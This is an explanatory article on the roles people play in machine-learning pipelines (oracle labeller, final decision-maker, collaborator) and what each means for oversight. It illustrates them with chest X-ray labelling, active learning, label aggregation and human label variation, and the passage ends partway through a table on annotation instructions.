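# The roles people play in machine-learning pipelines: oracle labeller, final decision-maker or collaborator, and what each means for oversight

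## What work do people do in a machine-learning pipeline?

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples rather than hand-written rules. A team that wants a program to recognise pneumonia on a chest X-ray gathers many X-rays, attaches an answer to each, and runs a procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs come close to those answers. The sequence of steps from choosing a problem to using the finished model is the machine-learning *pipeline*, and people work at every step.

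People work in machine-learning pipelines in three main roles. A *labeller*, also called an annotator, attaches an answer to an example so that a model can learn from it. A *final decision-maker* sees a model's output on a case and makes the decision that stands. A *collaborator* shares the work with a model and can influence the question, the method or the division of tasks as well as the answer. People in each role see different errors and have different ways to correct them. These differences affect *oversight*, which is the ability to notice that a system is wrong, to change what it does, and to be heard when doing so.

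### Labels, predictions and accuracy

A hospital that wants a model to flag chest X-rays for urgent attention needs images with answers, called *labels*, attached. Each image in ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, has one label for each of 14 conditions. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2018), which used the collection to build a diagnostic model, describes each label as 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is absent.

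*Training* is the search for a model whose outputs fit the labels. The output for a given image is the model's *prediction*, even when it concerns the present state of a lung and nothing in the future. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine people and models, set out the usual formulation. With *n* training images, the procedure looks for a function *f* that makes this average small:

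$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is an image, *y*ᵢ is its label, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the prediction, and *L* is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. The formula does not depend on who supplied *y*ᵢ or how sure that person was.

*Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the prediction matches the *ground truth*, the answer that a project treats as correct. It can mislead when a disease is rare. If 50 of 1,000 films show pneumonia, a model that marks every film clear is 95 per cent accurate but misses every case. Teams therefore also report *precision* (the share of flagged films that show the disease) and *recall* (the share of films showing the disease that the model flags).

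### The stages, and who works at each

**Choosing the task.** The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the jobs at each stage. For the design stage, its *Appendix A* lists data scientists, product managers, funders, experts in the field where the system will run, and members of the communities it will affect. Choices made at this stage limit everything later. For example, CheXpert, another large chest X-ray collection, covers 14 findings, and *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images* traces that list to a radiologist who read 1,000 reports. A model trained only on those labels has no output for a finding that the list omits.

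Data engineers and data providers collect the examples. CheXpert's 224,316 images come from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017, who influenced the model through their data but never interacted with it.

Specialists sometimes label data by hand. *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs* describes how this was done for VinDr-CXR, a set of 18,000 images from two Vietnamese hospitals. Three radiologists independently labelled each of the 15,000 training images, and five radiologists agreed on the labels of the 3,000 test images. The labels in the CheXpert dataset instead come from software that searched existing radiology reports for phrases on a list compiled by radiologists, and classified each mention of a finding as positive, negative or uncertain. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification*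 followed established practice and counted the uncertain mentions as negative. If a radiologist had written that pneumonia was uncertain, the image was therefore labelled as negative for pneumonia in training. The radiologist, who had written the report years earlier, had no part in that choice.

Language models can now do this sorting too. *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies* tested one against 687 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. In such a project, the software now supplies most of the labels, and the radiologists label a small set that the team uses to evaluate it.

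**Training.** Machine-learning engineers and data scientists choose the kind of model, tune its settings and run the training. *The Future of Human-AI Collaboration* (Dellermann, Calma and colleagues, 2021) describes choosing the model and tuning its settings as already partly automated.

**Testing.** A model can fit its training images and still fail on new ones, so teams hold some images back for testing. The work on resolution divided one collection, MIMIC-CXR, into 153,255 images for training, 18,139 for comparing versions of the model, and 43,793 for the final test. It split them by patient, so that no model could score well by recognising the chests of patients it had trained on. NIST's *Audience* (2023), a chapter of the same framework (which NIST is now revising), recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify it.

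During **deployment**, developers and system integrators connect the model to the hospital's software, and practitioners start using its output. According to *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026), fully autonomous reporting of chest X-rays remains uncommon, and most approved systems assist a clinician or sort the queue. Samir Abboud, chief of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, checks reports that a generative model has drafted. He told Mint that a report that used to take him as little as 75 seconds now takes about 45 (*Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*).

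**Monitoring.** Once the model is in use, operators, auditors and domain experts watch for problems. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, finds that technical teams may judge a system by statistics over the whole population, while the people who use it care whether individual cases fall on the right side of a threshold. According to the review, it is still unsettled when a person should step in, who should review which cases, and how to feed the expert's verdict back into the system.

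The same radiologist can work at several of these stages. She may label training films one month, sign reports with the model's advice the next, and work with the engineers to decide which findings the next version should detect. She has the same medical knowledge at each stage but can do different things with it.

### Four questions that separate the roles

Job titles do not show which role a person has. Four questions about the arrangement do.

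| | Labeller | Final decision-maker | Collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the cases? | The learning algorithm or the project team | The ordinary flow of work, or a rule that passes on certain cases | The person or the system |
| Who fixes the form of the answer? | The project team, in advance | The institution, for instance by requiring a signed report | The person can help to change it |
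| Whose answer stands in a disagreement? | The label in training; the labeller has no say over the model's later outputs | The person's | It depends on how they have divided the task |
| Whose performance do evaluators measure? | The model's | Ideally that of the person with the model; often the model's alone | That of the person and the model together |

Which errors a person can find depends a good deal on how the cases are chosen. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) catalogues ten common arrangements and states the human role in most of them. In *active learning*, software ranks the unlabelled examples by how much each should help the model, and a person labels the top few. Andersen and Maalej call this person an *oracle*, meaning a source that returns the correct answer to every query. In what they call *visual interactive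 learning*, the person is still a labeller but chooses what to label from a map of the whole dataset. A radiologist using such a map might notice a cluster of odd films from one scanner, which a queue of single images would hardly reveal.

The form of the answer also constrains people, though less visibly. *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports* notes that labelling schemes for chest X-rays range from a few labels to more than 180. A labeller with 14 boxes to tick cannot record a fifteenth finding. A final decision-maker can write what she likes in her report, but the model will keep flagging the same 14 things. Only a collaborator can get the list changed. The radiologist whose reading of 1,000 reports produced CheXpert's list had that kind of influence, although there was no model to share the work with yet.

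When a labeller and a model disagree during training, the loss counts the difference as the model's error, even if the model is right and the labeller made a mistake. After deployment the labeller is usually no longer involved, and a final decision-maker, if the hospital has provided for one, can reject the model's output.

### Who is in control

Computer scientists have put nearly all of this under one phrase, *human-in-the-loop*. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the phrase covers both an annotator who answers a learning system's queries and a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) propose keeping the phrase for systems in which the model makes the decision with people's help. They use *AI-in-the-loop* for systems in which people make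 the decision with the model's help.

Their examples are a video recommender and a physician. Viewers can correct the recommender, but software still picks the next video. The physician is about to prescribe oral steroids for a knee injury when a model flags that the patient has diabetes. She may change the prescription, or keep it because the pain is acute. One way to distinguish the two cases is to ask whether the work could continue without the model. The physician could still treat patients, but the recommender could not recommend anything.

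Natarajan and colleagues draw three differences from this, the first of which is about control. A human-in-the-loop system is a mostly autonomous program that may prompt people for specific help, while an AI-in-the-loop system intervenes in a decision process that people already run.

The two kinds of system also differ in how bias enters them. A human-in-the-loop system is exposed mainly to bias in historical data and in the knowledge that experts put into the model, so its designers have to ask how credible those experts are. An AI-in-the-loop system can inherit the same biases, and people may also misread its output. For example, a radiologist may trust the model only when it confirms what she already thought. The distinction is less clear than the paper's summary suggests, because another passage lists the human expert's biases among the chief problems of human-in-the-loop systems.

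The last difference is evaluation. Accuracy, precision and recall suit a system whose output is the decision, but when a system advises a person, they measure only the model's part in the decision. The hospital would need to know whether patients fare better when radiologists have the model. Natarajan and colleagues therefore call it essential to remove parts of such a system and see what changes.

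They sort a number of tasks into the two kinds. Two of the rows come from medicine:

| Task | Kind | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease | Automate (human-in-the-loop) | The model analyses patient data such as MRI scans and detects anomalies |
| Formulating a treatment plan | Collaborate (AI-in-the-loop) | The physician selects and tailors a plan from candidates that the model generates |

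The paper is a position piece without experiments, so the table records its authors' judgement. They add that the two kinds are usually nested. A well-defined task, such as finding interactions between drugs, looks suitable for automation, but it is part of general diagnosis, where a person has to be in charge.

The same task can give a person different roles, depending on how an institution arranges it. Mitchell Katz, head of New York's public hospital system, has proposed that AI read breast-screening images first and that radiologists see only those it flags as abnormal, as Futurism reported in *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*. A San Diego radiologist replied that AI-only reads would kill patients. Under Katz's proposal, radiologists would make the final decision on every flagged image but would not see the others, including any that showed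 a cancer the model had missed.

Of the three roles, labellers fall under human-in-the-loop, while final decision-makers and collaborators both fall under AI-in-the-loop. A physician who picks from the model's list of treatments is a final decision-maker, and one who reworks the criteria behind the list is a collaborator. Both are in control, but only the collaborator can repair a bad list.

Punzi and colleagues sort systems by the order of the steps. In *human overseeing*, the model predicts and a person accepts or rejects the prediction. In *learning to abstain*, another program sends each case to either the model or the person, and whichever receives it decides alone. In *learning together*, the person and the model share their reasoning and correct each other's over several rounds. The paper's running example is a forum whose moderators look for hate speech and for users at risk of self-harm.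 Punzi and colleagues write the overseer's job as a function that takes the message, the model's prediction and the person's own expertise, and returns "accept" or "reject". This limits the job, because neither answer lets the overseer say that the question itself is wrong.

Oversight also exposes a gap in dividing roles by who has control. If a flagged message stays up until a moderator approves its removal, the moderator decides. If the message comes down immediately and the moderator may restore it, the model decides unless someone intervenes. The moderator's screen could have the same buttons in both cases, but Baum and Laux call the person a gate in the first and a switch in the second.

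### Correcting a label and overriding an output

Suppose the radiologist finds a training film labelled 0 for pneumonia although the lung plainly shows it. She changes the label to 1. This changes one term in the training average, so after the next training run the model's output may shift slightly on any film it processes. The correction doesn't help the patient in the film, which may be years old. Films in CheXpert, for example, date from 2017 or earlier.

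Now suppose she is signing reports, and the deployed model flags pneumonia where she sees only a shadow from a skin fold. She overrides the flag, and the patient gets a correct report. Her override doesn't change the model's parameters, so a similar shadow on another patient's film may well trigger the same flag next week, and perhaps a more tired colleague will accept it.

A model can learn from users' overrides, but only if somebody sets up a way to retrain it on them. Andersen and Maalej treat correction and retraining as separate patterns. One is a button that lets users correct an output, and the other is a routine that regularly retrains the model on labels gathered in use. A hospital that has the button but no retraining corrects some reports without changing the model. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) advise anyone who sees the phrase "human in the loop" to ask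 whether the person acts during training or during decision-making, since learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight".

If a radiologist signs a model's draft report without noticing a mistake, and the hospital later extracts training labels from its signed reports, the mistake enters the training data as ground truth and is attributed to her.

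## What is assumed when a person is treated as an oracle?

Labelling can be slow. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) cites an estimate that marking up the individual sounds in one minute of speech takes nearly seven hours. A hospital with 100,000 unlabelled chest X-rays can't ask its radiologists to read them all again. In active learning, software picks the examples and a person labels only those, which makes good use of limited labelling time. Much of the early research took the name *oracle* literally and assumed that this person is always right. The assumption made the mathematics easier, but real radiologists make mistakes.

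### How the algorithm picks a film

For the hospital, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Radiologists label a small starting set of films.
2. The team trains a first model on those films.
3. The model gives every film in the unlabelled pool a probability of disease, and a selection rule turns each probability into a score.
4. A radiologist labels the film with the highest score.
5. The software adds that film and its label to the training set, retrains the model and goes back to step 3.

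The loop ends when the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough. Retraining after every film is slow, so teams often ask for labels in batches. The highest-scoring films may then be nearly identical. Settles describes batch methods that also select for variety.

The commonest selection rule is *uncertainty sampling*, which queries the film whose label the model predicts with least certainty. One measure of uncertainty is entropy:

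$$H(x) = -\sum_i P(y_i \mid x)\,\log_2 P(y_i \mid x)$$

Here *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to label *y*ᵢ for film *x*. With two possible labels, entropy runs from 0 bits, when the model gives one label a probability of 1, to 1 bit, when it gives each label 0.5. Take three films:

| Film | Probability of disease | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) | 0.29 bits |
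| B | 0.60 | −(0.60 log₂ 0.60 + 0.40 log₂ 0.40) | 0.97 bits |
| C | 0.52 | −(0.52 log₂ 0.52 + 0.48 log₂ 0.48) | 1.00 bits |

Film C goes to the radiologist. Film B is close behind it, and film A is nowhere near.

Common measures of uncertainty all select the film whose probability is nearest 0.5 when there are two labels, but they can select different films when there are three or more. Suppose a model gives one film probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 for pneumonia, fluid and a clear lung, and gives another 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The second film has the higher entropy (1.5 bits against 1.0), so an entropy rule selects it. *Margin sampling* selects the first, because the gap between its two most likely labels is smaller. Settles reports mixed results from comparisons of these rules, although all of them generally did better than choosing films to label at random.

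He gives two examples of the gain. In the first, a model had to separate 400 artificial points into two groups. It reached 70 per cent accuracy with 30 randomly chosen labels and 90 per cent with 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling. In the second, a model sorted 2,000 online posts into baseball and hockey. After 30 labels, it had reached 81 per cent accuracy with uncertainty sampling and 73 per cent with random selection. The posts came from newsgroups about one sport or the other, so the correct labels already existed. The oracle was perfect because the software looked up these labels instead of asking a person.

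In a 1992 active-learning experiment, Lang and Baum had a program generate images of handwritten characters and asked people to label them. Settles recounts that many of the images were hybrids with no recognisable symbol, so people could not label them. Drawing queries from a pool of real examples avoids that problem, but it still relies on other assumptions about the person.

### Relaxing the assumptions

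Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, listed four properties of the standard oracle: it is never wrong, it always answers, there is only one, and it charges the same for every answer. Treating a person as an oracle usually also means assuming that their accuracy doesn't change with fatigue or practice, and that each example has one right answer.

Donmez and Carbonell relaxed each of the four separately, with a method that chooses the example and the labeller jointly within a fixed budget. Wray and Zilberstein (2016), in *A POMDP Formulation of Proactive Learning*, put all four relaxations into a single problem. They write the usefulness of sending example *x* to labeller *o* as

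$$U(x,o) = \frac{P_r(x,o)\;P_c(x,o)\;V(x,o)}{C(x,o)}$$

where *P*ᵣ is the probability that the labeller responds, *P*꜀ the probability that the response is correct, *V* the value of the label to the model and *C* its cost. Suppose a consultant answers half of all requests, is right 95 per cent of the time and costs £20 a film. A trainee answers 90 per cent, is right 80 per cent of the time and costs £5. If the label is worth 1 unit from either of them, the consultant scores about 0.024 and the trainee 0.144. The trainee gets the film, and the hospital accepts that about one in five of the trainee's labels will be wrong.

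Wray and Zilberstein note that a laboratory's contract may state those probabilities. Otherwise, their method spends part of the budget on a few typical examples, trains a first classifier on the answers, and estimates the rest. The estimated chance that a labeller is right about an example rises with that classifier's confidence. This is a weak check on the labeller, because a confident classifier may be wrong.

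A labeller may decline to answer because she hasn't yet decided what the label means. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who labels web pages as being about basketball or not. She has no difficulty until she reaches a page of basketball jerseys. She answers "I don't know" to that page and several like it, then settles on a rule and applies it to all such pages. Researchers had observed this in earlier experiments with categories such as cooking, gardening and travel.

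Huang and colleagues used a single probability, β, for the chance that a new query of a puzzling kind leads the labeller to decide how to label that kind. On average this takes about 1/β queries, so with β = 0.1 roughly ten go unanswered first. They proved that active learning still reaches its target accuracy, but needs extra queries, whose number grows with 1/β in the worst case. They assumed that the labeller's rule is correct and permanent once she has it. But a radiologist who decides at the tenth doubtful film that old scarring doesn't count as disease has helped to define the category, and a colleague might have defined it differently.

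Settles gives two reasons why even experts mislabel: some examples are hard, and people get distracted or tired. One remedy is to collect several labels for a doubtful example, which requires a rule for combining them when they conflict. Another is to estimate each labeller's accuracy during the project and send later queries to the more reliable ones. This second remedy works only if accuracy stays constant, so it doesn't help with a radiologist who becomes less careful during the day. In 2010 Settles listed how to handle labellers whose quality changes over time as an open question.

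Asking a person for fewer labels doesn't always reduce their work. Settles and two colleagues analysed four datasets with real labelling costs and found that in some fields the cost varied considerably between examples and between people. An active learner that ignored this variation might do no better than random selection. Dividing an example's informativeness by its cost, as the formula above does, didn't reliably solve the problem in several of their language tasks, even with the true costs.

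The best way to choose examples may also depend on who labels them. Settles describes a study by Baldridge and Palmer in which one expert and one novice labelled text in a rare language. The expert worked more efficiently when uncertainty sampling chose the passages, while the novice worked more efficiently when they were chosen at random. A study of two people is only weak evidence, but it counts against treating labellers as interchangeable.

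*Cost-Accuracy Aware Adaptive Labeling for Active Learning* (2021) cites social-science research in which pay affected the quality of people's work, but the effect varied by task and over time, so a hospital can't assume that doubling the fee will get it better labels.

Changing the question can also save money. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Active Learning* (2025) proposes queries about groups, such as whether any of several patients has a given disease. A laboratory can answer that with one test on a mixture of their samples. Asking a radiologist would save much less, since she would still have to look through the films until she found a diseased one.

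### When there is more than one right answer

Most of this work still assumed that each example has one true label, and treated any departure from it as error. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that assumption. *Human label variation* is disagreement between labellers that isn't caused by mistakes. If six of ten careful radiologists see pneumonia in film B, the most faithful label may be 0.6 rather than 1 or 0.

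A model that predicts 0.60 for film B matches the radiologists exactly, but the film's entropy is still 0.97 bits. Uncertainty sampling therefore keeps the film near the top of the queue, and the hospital pays for more opinions on it even though the model has little left to learn about it.

Gruber and colleagues discuss an earlier remedy by Baumler and others. A second model predicts how much labellers will disagree about each film, and the selection rule ranks films by the gap between this predicted disagreement and the first model's entropy, largest first. Film B has almost no gap, so it moves down the queue. If radiologists would all agree about film C, its gap is about 1 bit and it stays at the top.

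Dropping the assumption of a single right answer changes other steps too. The training loss has to compare distributions of labels instead of counting right and wrong answers, and the project has to choose who labels a film as well as which film to label. Mistakes also become hard to define. Gruber and colleagues find that most existing methods treat disagreement as either all error or all legitimate, and neither approach is right for a group of radiologists in which some are unsure and one is careless. Their paper proposes a framework but reports no experiments, and they say several of the changes still need testing.

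### Language models as labellers

Teams now also give labelling work to language models. Gruber and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a model proposes a label and a person confirms or adjusts it. A language model can reduce costs, and it can return a whole distribution over the possible labels, which people rarely do. But Gruber and colleagues say it is an open question whether these labels are reliable, and they name bias and a lack of accountability as problems.

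A project therefore has to measure agreement with people on its own data, as the radiology team did with its 687 hand-labelled reports. It also matters which examples they agree on. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* analyses theoretically when a cheap, fallible labeller reduces the number of queries to a reliable one. The reduction depends on how often the two agree about examples close to the decision boundary, where small differences in a film change the answer. A language model could match radiologists on 95 per cent of all reports and still be a poor substitute for them if most of those reports were easy and its mistakes fell on the doubtful ones.

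Checking a sample of labels has limits. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 reports and a radiologist checks 200 of them at random. She finds 10 wrong labels, which is 5 per cent. The true rate probably lies between about 3 and 9 per cent, so several hundred wrong labels remain among the reports she hasn't seen. She also learns very little about rare findings. A condition mentioned in one report out of 200 will turn up about once in her sample, and one case is too few to show whether the model labels it well.

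The kind of mistake also matters. A tired radiologist's slips are likely to be scattered, so a second reader will often catch them. A language model that misinterprets a phrase may do so in every report that contains it, and running the model again will probably repeat the mistake. The person who checks the sample is well placed to notice such a pattern if she sees enough examples, but she also needs some way to get the instructions changed.

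The labeller's job thus changes from supplying answers to checking them, and she usually sees the proposed answer before forming her own. In Baldridge and Palmer's study, labels suggested by software helped the novice but did little for the expert. That software was far cruder than a current language model, but the result raises the possibility that the people whom suggestions help most are the least able to tell when one is wrong.

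### Which errors reach the labeller

In active learning, the selection rule determines which examples people see. Suppose a model gives a chest film a 0.95 probability of disease, but the lung is healthy. Perhaps the model has learned to associate disease with a mark that one scanner prints in the corner. A radiologist would see the mistake at once, but the rule fills her queue with films near 0.5, so she never reaches this one. Unless labels on other films happen to correct the model's prediction, the error remains, as do similar errors on other films from that scanner.

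More labels do not always help. In a standard constructed example, an algorithm always queries the point nearest its current dividing line. Even with unlimited labels, it settles on a classifier with 5 per cent error when one with 2.5 per cent was available, because the starting sample put the line in the wrong region and the queries never left that region.

Other selection rules can miss the same kind of mistake. *Query by committee* trains several models and requests labels for the examples on which they disagree most, so it passes over a mistake that all of them make. The rule based on human disagreement doesn't rank film A highly either. If every radiologist would call the lung healthy, the predicted disagreement is 0 and the gap is only 0.29 bits, far below film C's.

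A hospital can reduce the problem by adding randomly chosen films to the queue. If one film in a hundred contains such an error, 100 random films will include about one. This is an expensive way to find errors, but it catches some that would otherwise be missed. A carefully labelled random test set can reveal the same errors at the end of training. Both remedies require someone to decide to check cases where the model is confident, and the labeller can't make that decision. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, describe the person in such systems as mainly a "service provider".

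The labeller doesn't find out what her answers do, either. Once she has labelled film C, the software adds it to the training set and moves on to the next query without showing her whether the label changed the model or improved it. She may notice that the films in her queue keep coming from the same scanner, but she can't report this on the form, which accepts only a 1 or a 0.

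## Whose answer counts when labellers disagree?

Suppose five radiologists label the same chest film. Three enter 1 for pneumonia and two enter 0. The training formula expects one label per film, so the hospital needs a rule that turns five answers into something a model can learn from. Researchers call this step *aggregation*. The common rules treat the two dissenting radiologists quite differently:

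| Rule | What the model trains on | What happens to the two 0s |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | They disappear |
| Adjudication | The label that a senior expert chooses | They count only if the expert agrees with them |
| Weighting by reliability | The most probable answer, given each labeller's estimated accuracy | They can win if the two radiologists are more accurate |
| Full distribution | 0.6 | They survive as a share of the vote, without names |
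| A model of each labeller | All five labels, kept separate | They survive with the radiologists' identities |

### What a 3–2 vote is worth

Majority vote is cheap, and it works well when labellers are independent and usually right. If each of the five is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. But that figure covers all films, including those on which everybody agrees. If pneumonia and a clear lung were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the three are right about a film that splits them 3–2 is only

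$$\frac{0.7^3 \times 0.3^2}{0.7^3 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3^3 \times 0.7^2} = 0.70$$

In a 3–2 vote, two votes on each side cancel, so the hospital has exactly as much evidence as one radiologist's vote would give it. A 3–2 vote for pneumonia is less reliable when the disease is rare. If 5 per cent of the films show pneumonia, such a vote is right with probability 0.11.

Now go back to even odds, but suppose that the three are right 60 per cent of the time and the two 90 per cent:

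$$\frac{0.6^3 \times 0.1^2}{0.6^3 \times 0.1^2 + 0.4^3 \times 0.9^2} = 0.04$$

The two dissenters are almost certainly right, and majority vote still labels the film 1.

The hospital could instead send films its labellers disagree on to a senior radiologist for *adjudication*. This helps if she knows better, but experts disagree too. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, cite an expected disagreement of around 44 per cent between two experts who classify the unstated links between sentences, such as cause or contrast. On a task like that, the final label depends heavily on who adjudicates.

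Some teams discard the examples on which labellers disagree. Plank (2022) warns in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that this wastes data and can produce a worse model. Discarding these examples would also leave the hospital's model untrained on the films that radiologists find hardest.

### Estimating who is reliable

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for weighting labellers without knowing any correct answers in advance. According to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), they designed it to combine doctors' clinical diagnoses. The method works because accurate people tend to agree with one another. Two independent radiologists who are each right 90 per cent of the time give the same answer on 82 per cent of films, while two who are each right 60 per cent of the time agree on only 52 per cent.

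*DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method on labelled videos, sets out the steps. For the hospital they would be:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for every film.
2. Compare each radiologist's labels with the provisional answers and estimate her error rates.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to radiologists with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies, such as a fixed number of rounds.

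With the three weaker and two stronger radiologists and many films, the first majority vote is right about 88 per cent of the time. Measured against that vote, the stronger two appear to be 86 per cent accurate and the weaker three 68 per cent. Those estimates are wrong, but close enough to reverse the verdict on the split film, where the probability that the three are right falls to 0.22. Further rounds bring the estimates closer to the true 90 and 60 per cent.

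The full method estimates more than one accuracy figure per person. It gives each labeller a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often she enters each label for each true answer. The probability that a film's true answer *z* is *k* is then

$$P(z = k \mid r_1, \dots, r_m) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{m} \phi_j(k, r_j)$$

Here π*ₖ* is the share of films whose true answer is *k*, *rⱼ* is the label from radiologist *j*, and φ*ⱼ*(*k*, *r*) is the probability that she enters *r* when the truth is *k*. A cautious radiologist might flag 95 per cent of pneumonias but also 30 per cent of clear lungs. The odds of pneumonia roughly triple (0.95 ÷ 0.30) when she enters 1, for pneumonia, and fall by a factor of 14 (0.70 ÷ 0.05) when she enters 0, for clear. Her "clear" labels should therefore count for much more than her "pneumonia" labels.

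The model assumes that a labeller's behaviour stays constant and that labellers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the model also ignores how hard each example is. All of these assumptions can fail in hospitals. Radiologists get tired, some films mislead nearly everyone, and three radiologists who trained under the same teacher may share a misreading. Because those three agree, the calculation gives them higher reliability scores than the two colleagues who are right. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement, notes that later methods also estimate difficulty. Those methods still look for one hidden true label per example and treat disagreement as noise.

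### When the question is whether a comment is offensive

The calculations above assumed that each person is right some percentage of the time. For the film, a later scan could in principle show who was right. But if three labellers call an online comment offensive and two do not, no such test exists unless somebody has written down what counts as offensive.

Dawid and Skene's method would still give every labeller a reliability score from these labels, but the score would mostly measure how often each one agrees with the rest. A labeller who recognises a slur that the others don't know would get a low weight for it.

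Many researchers treat disagreement between labellers as information. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, trace this view to two earlier works. In 2015, Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the example rather than a labeller's error. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, whereas one answer should have pulled ahead if the disagreement came from random mistakes. Plank reports that they judged the variation plausible in at least 20 per cent of their data.

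Plank proposed the term *human label variation* for such differences because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. She contrasts asking whether "learn" is a verb, where a single answer makes sense, with asking whether a comment is toxic, where it often doesn't. Questions about medical images can be of either kind. In *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026) had students grade how much hair covers a skin lesion, which one person could reasonably call "some" and another "a lot". *Perspectivism* is the position that datasets and models should preserve such differences.

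The main reply is that much of the variation is error. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which labellers gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks. Labellers who contradict themselves that often are not always expressing a settled view. Some also choose whatever answers maximise their pay. Yung and colleagues add that labellers may differ because a task is mentally demanding, which has little to do with values. Gruber and colleagues point out that people can argue in a circle, inferring that a task is subjective because labellers disagree, then treating the disagreement as legitimate because the task is subjective.

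Breaking that circle takes evidence beyond the labels. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied social-media posts from the HateXplain dataset that divided labellers between "hateful" and "offensive". The labellers had also highlighted the words behind their choices. In 58 per cent of the pairs who chose different labels, the two people's highlights overlapped by more than half, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This counts against the idea that one of them had misread the post, but pairs who chose the same label overlapped about as much, which weakens the evidence. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that three labellers per post are too few to tell whether someone who disagreed had a different threshold for "hateful" or had made a mistake.

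### Separating the sources of disagreement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a kind of measurement, much as survey researchers treat answers to a questionnaire. They write the label that person *i* gives to example *j* on occasion *t* as

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\; \beta_j,\; \rho_i,\; \sigma_{ijt})$$

The parts are easiest to see with comments that people have to label as offensive or not:

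| Part | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared truth | μ*ⱼ* | The reading of a comment that people have in common |
| Personal truth | μ*ⱼ* + δ*ᵢⱼ* | One person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does |
| Item difficulty | β*ⱼ* | "Oh, that's just perfect" may or may not be sarcastic |
| Labeller tendency | ρ*ᵢ* | Someone who considers sarcasm offensive regularly fails to spot it |
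| Momentary noise | σ*ᵢⱼₜ* | A distracted person presses the wrong button |

Each source of disagreement calls for a different remedy. More context can make a comment less ambiguous, training may help a labeller who misses sarcasm, and a second reading can catch a slip. None of these will remove a difference in personal truth, and continuing to try will waste the project's money.

Chew and colleagues tested the framework on 500 sentence pairs from a natural language inference dataset. Four people labelled each pair and explained their choices. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. A labeller who rejected her own earlier answer had made an error by her own standard.

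Labels on ambiguous sentence pairs had about nine times the odds of differing from the consensus, yet people were less likely to reject their own labels on those pairs (0.68 times the odds). When errors were defined as labels that people rejected as their own, they depended heavily on the labeller and hardly at all on the sentence pair. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits personal truths better than a single shared one.

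The evidence is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. When people judged one another's labels, the sentence pairs accounted for nearly as much variation as the judges did. The measure of ambiguity came from the labelling patterns themselves. Four people is also a very small sample for estimating how much labellers differ. Chew and colleagues warn that two people may agree consistently because they learned the same shortcut.

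### Asking for a rule or for an opinion

A project can partly decide whose answer counts before labelling begins, through the instructions it gives labellers. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. *Prescriptive* instructions give labellers a rule to apply, so disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear. *Descriptive* instructions ask labellers for their own views, so disagreement may be what the project wanted to learn about.

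Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
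| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

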